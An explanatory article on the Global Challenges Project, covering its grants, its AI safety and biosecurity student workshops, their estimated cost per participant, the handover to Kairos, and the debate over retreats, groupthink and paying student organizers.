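In spring 2021, while Brown's group was running its projects program, Abele and three colleagues got funding to help organizers at other universities. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave them two grants worth $139,200 in total. The larger one, $84,000, mostly paid a year's salaries for Abele and James Aung to work full-time and Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight to work half-time, at most $28,000 for each full-time post.

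Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the grants, supported them more because of the people than their plan. Abele and Aung had led the groups at Brown and Oxford, reputedly two of the most successful in the movement. Aung had helped develop a career mentoring program for students, and Abele had run an intercollegiate projects program, almost certainly SHIPs. The Centre for Effective Altruism was already building support for university groups, but Shlegeris thought the work was important enough for several teams to try it at once.

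### What GCP offered organizers

The team, at first called the Student Career Team, planned to write workshops that any group could run and to hold events for organizers. Forristal would travel to give introductory talks. The smaller grant, of $55,200, paid for about ten organizers to live together in Oxford over the summer, in a program that Abele and Aung ran. Some came from groups that had barely started. Shlegeris expected those groups to do noticeably better if their organizers spent a summer with experienced ones.

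The idea is plausible because much of what an organizer needs to know, such as how to turn down an applicant who is also a friend, is hard to put in a manual. But it was expensive, at about $5,500 a person, and the organizers it trained would also graduate.

By the end of 2021 the team had taken the name GCP. According to *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), it had also taken on EA Books Direct, a book giveaway service, and was advising university groups and managing some of them. Abele, Aung and Sleight were leading the team. The fund gave it another $174,000. Before renewing, Shlegeris had planned to find out whether organizers thought the team had helped them and to judge the quality of its materials. He ended up "very excited", especially about the Oxford summer, but the fund published no feedback from organizers.

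In April 2022, GCP released its guide to running retreats as part of an online handbook. The guide estimates how long each stage of planning takes. Later that month, GCP and the Centre for Effective Altruism planned a three-night gathering on a farm in the British countryside. GCP's *About the Group Organiser Summit* invited active organizers of any EA student group to apply. Attendance would be free, and GCP would also cover the cost of attending a conference in London just beforehand.

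### The three-day student workshops

GCP became better known for its student workshops, but Abele's role in them is unclear. It advertised a free workshop in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break for students who wanted to think seriously about existential risk. Abele was probably still at GCP if this was in 2022, but she had left by Thanksgiving 2023. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a 2023 forum post, a former president of Columbia University's group recalls pushing students to apply to GCP workshops, probably during the 2022–23 academic year. GCP had therefore likely started the workshops by March 2023, when Abele moved to AI evaluation, but no public source names one that she ran.

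The application for the workshops planned for 2025 took students 15 to 30 minutes. The Global Challenges Project accepted applications from people aged 18 or over who had shown some interest in AI safety or biosecurity, including those who weren't sure how much either mattered. It tried to pick the applicants who would benefit most at their current stage, then assigned them reading on the basics of both fields.

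Over the three days, attendees heard overviews of AI safety and biosecurity, discussed them with other students, met professionals in those fields and got career advice. GCP said it wanted students to form their own views. It didn't mention in its announcement any follow-up after students went home, which is when they have to decide whether to change courses or apply for an internship.

GCP planned six workshops that year, three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. GCP's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop* puts typical attendance at 20 to 35. The $35 ticket included meals and a bed, and students who couldn't otherwise come could ask for help with travel.

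Global Challenges Project's 2025 job advertisement, *Events Associate*, offered $4,000 to $5,000 per workshop for 10 to 20 hours of work a week beforehand and 14-hour days during the event. The associate would select applicants, deliver sessions and support attendees. Giving one person all three jobs is convenient for a small organization, but a student who has doubts during the workshop may have to raise them with the person who selected and taught that student.

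### What the workshops cost

Most of the figures for GCP's funding come from funders' announcements. The July 2022 and November 2024 figures are rounded and come from Longterm Wiki's *Support for the Global Challenges Project*, a page in a grants database.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $139,200 | Salaries; Oxford summer for organizers |
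| Late 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $174,000 | Core team; university groups managed by GCP |
| July 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $50,000 | General support |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $687,589 | Projects including a summer program for group leaders and mentoring |
| March 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $441,000 | Student workshops |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $496,000 | General support |

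These grants total about $2 million, but GCP had received only $363,200 of that before the month Abele changed jobs. The largest grant came that month, so other people must have run most of what it paid for. It was still for supporting organizers and community members, and a grant specifically for student workshops came only a year later.

GCP doesn't seem to have published a cost per participant. If the November 2024 grant paid only for the six workshops planned for 2025, the cost would be about $4,100 per person with 20 attendees at each workshop (120 people), or about $2,400 with 35 (210 people). If GCP canceled one of the six, the range would be roughly $2,800 to $5,000. The true figure would be higher if GCP also spent money left over from an earlier grant, and lower if some of the new grant was for 2026. Ticket sales would barely change these estimates, since 210 tickets bring in $7,350.

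A workshop place costs about as much as a cheap used car. That could be a bargain if a few students in each group go on to useful careers they wouldn't otherwise have found, but quite wasteful if they would have pursued those careers anyway.

### The handover to Kairos

GCP's leaders left for other jobs, and Kairos, the organization that runs SPAR, took over the workshops. Topaz announced the handover and said the workshops would pause and probably restart in March or April 2026. The Oxford workshop planned for December 2025 may therefore not have happened.

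Kairos did reopen applications, a little late. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *2026 Global Challenges Project Workshop* listed a workshop in Oxford with a deadline of May 21, 2026. No account of the event appears to be public, but Kairos evidently plans to continue. By September, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Program Manager, Global Challenges Project*, it was hiring someone to run a range of residential workshops for $140,000 a year, which is slightly more than the two grants that launched GCP.

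Topaz justified the takeover partly by comparing GCP with SPAR, the remote research program. GCP cost about the same per participant, and Kairos believed GCP's impact on participants was within a factor of ten of SPAR's. Topaz mentioned data suggesting a strong track record but published none of it.

Even if the claim is true, it leaves GCP's cost-effectiveness very uncertain. If 100 places in either program cost $300,000, and SPAR leads five people into AI safety who wouldn't otherwise have gone, then a program within a factor of ten of SPAR could add anywhere from 50 people to half a person, at $6,000 to $600,000 per additional person. Topaz probably meant that GCP might be somewhat less effective than SPAR, but even if GCP has between a tenth of SPAR's effect and all of it, the cost per additional person is between $60,000 and $600,000. A funder might support the program at $60,000 per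 person but not at $600,000.

Topaz had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the ratio. The workshops can bring in generalists and people without technical training, many of whom would have trouble getting a research mentor. If those people have few other ways to enter the field, a workshop could be worth running even if it does less for each participant than SPAR.

### Why organizers like retreats

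The best-known argument for events like these came out in April 2022, while Abele was still at GCP. *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, 2022) called retreats massively more effective than ordinary activities such as introductory fellowships and speakers. Students in a classroom are used to discussing an idea without acting on it. On a retreat they have a couple of days to ask whether the idea should change their plans, and they can talk to people who have already changed theirs. Trevor Levin, who wrote the post, thought this mattered because ambitious students choose careers largely by what kind of person they think they are.

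Levin recommended holding retreats early in the semester, for at least one night and preferably two, with plenty of time for walks and conversations in pairs. Levin also recommended that newcomers make up less than half the group. This limit probably helps newcomers learn faster, but it also means that most of the people they meet already agree with the organizers.

When a commenter asked for numbers, Levin guessed that 5 to 10 percent of attendees made major changes to their priorities. A recent retreat for Harvard's group had about 32 attendees and took 10 to 12 hours to plan. If the guess was right, two or three people changed direction, which works out to around five hours of planning for each. Few student group activities could match that. But Levin wasn't confident in the guess, and the estimate leaves out the money and the weekend itself. Another retreat, on policy in Washington, had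 taken about 35 hours to plan. The commenter had made many connections at such events but hadn't become noticeably more motivated.

In August 2023 Levin withdrew most of the argument, writing that retreats cost more than the post had assumed and that student groups should mainly be places on campus to learn and work together. Levin thought any event they did hold should be for people with a particular interest, such as students considering AI policy who want to meet people in that field. GCP's later workshops, with set subjects and assigned reading, are closer to that kind of event than to a weekend of general bonding. Levin had also come to see some merit in the complaint from Columbia.

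### The complaint from Columbia

The former president, whom commenters call Dave, had joined the group as a first-year student. Three months later the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference, followed by a retreat for community builders. Almost everyone he met there said AI safety was the most important problem. He knew he shouldn't let this sway him too much, but he went home believing it, and it took him several months to conclude that he had never had good reasons for that belief.

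*University EA Groups Need Fixing* describes how he thinks this happens. People who are far from home and new to a group don't want to stand out by disagreeing. They hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, and the schedule leaves no time to look up counterarguments. So they trust the speakers. If they read the counterarguments later, they already believe the claims strongly.

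He admits he did something similar to other people. At the end of one introductory fellowship, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, GCP workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. The workshops may have selected fairly among their applicants, but an organizer like him had already chosen whom to encourage to apply.

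One commenter replied that two students out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can decide that climate change matters most. An organizer at the University of Waterloo had seen none of these problems and thought the title should have named only Columbia. But someone who had helped restart a group elsewhere described an almost identical experience and had left because of it.

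The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team also replied, and apologized because Dave had attended one of her team's summits, not a GCP workshop. She agreed that retreats can go very well or very badly, but rejected the idea that they work mainly by weakening people's judgment. She said people rarely set aside time to think about large questions, and a retreat lets them do that and meet someone who has acted on the answers. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt she didn't belong, but she was glad she went. She also thought it important that people have another community to go home to.

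Dave and the head of the groups team both describe retreats as taking people out of their usual surroundings to spend days with enthusiasts, but they disagree about whether people think better there. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, said the center used the same intensity on purpose and knew this was risky. But its workshops taught ways of thinking and didn't push a cause, even though many of the staff cared deeply about existential risk.

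GCP's workshops fall somewhere in between. Assigned reading lets students arrive with objections, especially if the list includes some good critics. But a program that covers only AI and biological risks can't give a fair hearing to the view that malaria matters more. The staff work 14-hour days, so attendees probably don't have much time to read.

### Paying organizers

The other complaint was that organizers were paid too much. Dave had received what he called an "outrageous" amount for running a club, and he doubted that the money made him or other organizers work more. He wanted funders to pay only students who needed it, or at least to cut the rate to something like $15 an hour.

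A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* worried that students who believe funders prefer AI safety may promote it a bit more than they otherwise would, then gradually come to believe in it because it's uncomfortable to promote something you doubt. This could happen without the students being dishonest or even noticing. Another commenter pointed out that high pay attracts people who want the pay, and that a student club has no good way to identify or remove them. Someone replied that organizers had to apply separately for the funding and go through an interview, which should keep out some of these people.

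The head of the groups team had worked part-time jobs in college, and being paid let her spend those hours on her group instead. A stipend frees up time for a student in that position, but it may only give one with rich parents a reason to keep the funder happy. Paying according to need would distinguish between these students, though she said need was hard to track. Her team had made its stipends optional and was considering dropping them. Its support program later offered none, according to *Launch and grow your university group*, though the Centre invited people to get in touch if this affected their ability to apply.

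### How an organizer could notice undue pressure

No formal evaluation of GCP's workshops, or of similar retreats, appears to be public. Organizations mostly report whether people were satisfied or gave a program credit. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *One of the Highest-Impact Things You Can Do As A Student?* reports an average satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10 for its mentors. The Centre also said that a pilot retreat for organizers "worked well", even as it paused its regular one. A student who has been talked into something can be very satisfied, so scores like these can't show whether Dave's complaint is right.

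An organizer could learn more by asking attendees a few anonymous questions a week before the event, on the last afternoon and again three months later. The questions might include how likely they think an AI catastrophe is this century and what they think is the best argument against working on AI safety. If the average estimate rises from 5 percent to 30 percent over the weekend but is back at 8 percent three months later, the atmosphere probably caused most of the increase, though some people may just have forgotten the arguments. If the estimate stays at 30 percent and people write down better objections than before, that reflects much better on the workshop.

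The simplest check during the event is to ask people who agree with the organizers to explain why in their own words. Commenters on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* suggested this, as well as asking for the strongest counterargument to whatever someone has just claimed. Organizers can also listen at dinner for whether people are questioned only when they disagree. Dave noticed that nobody asked him why when he said he prioritized AI safety, but he had to defend himself when he said he didn't.

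Organizers can also watch themselves for signs of pushing too hard. Dave ran his own retreat for students from four universities. The atmosphere was good, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone. An organizer who feels that way afterward was probably pushing harder than they realized. They could start by calling the students who weren't convinced.
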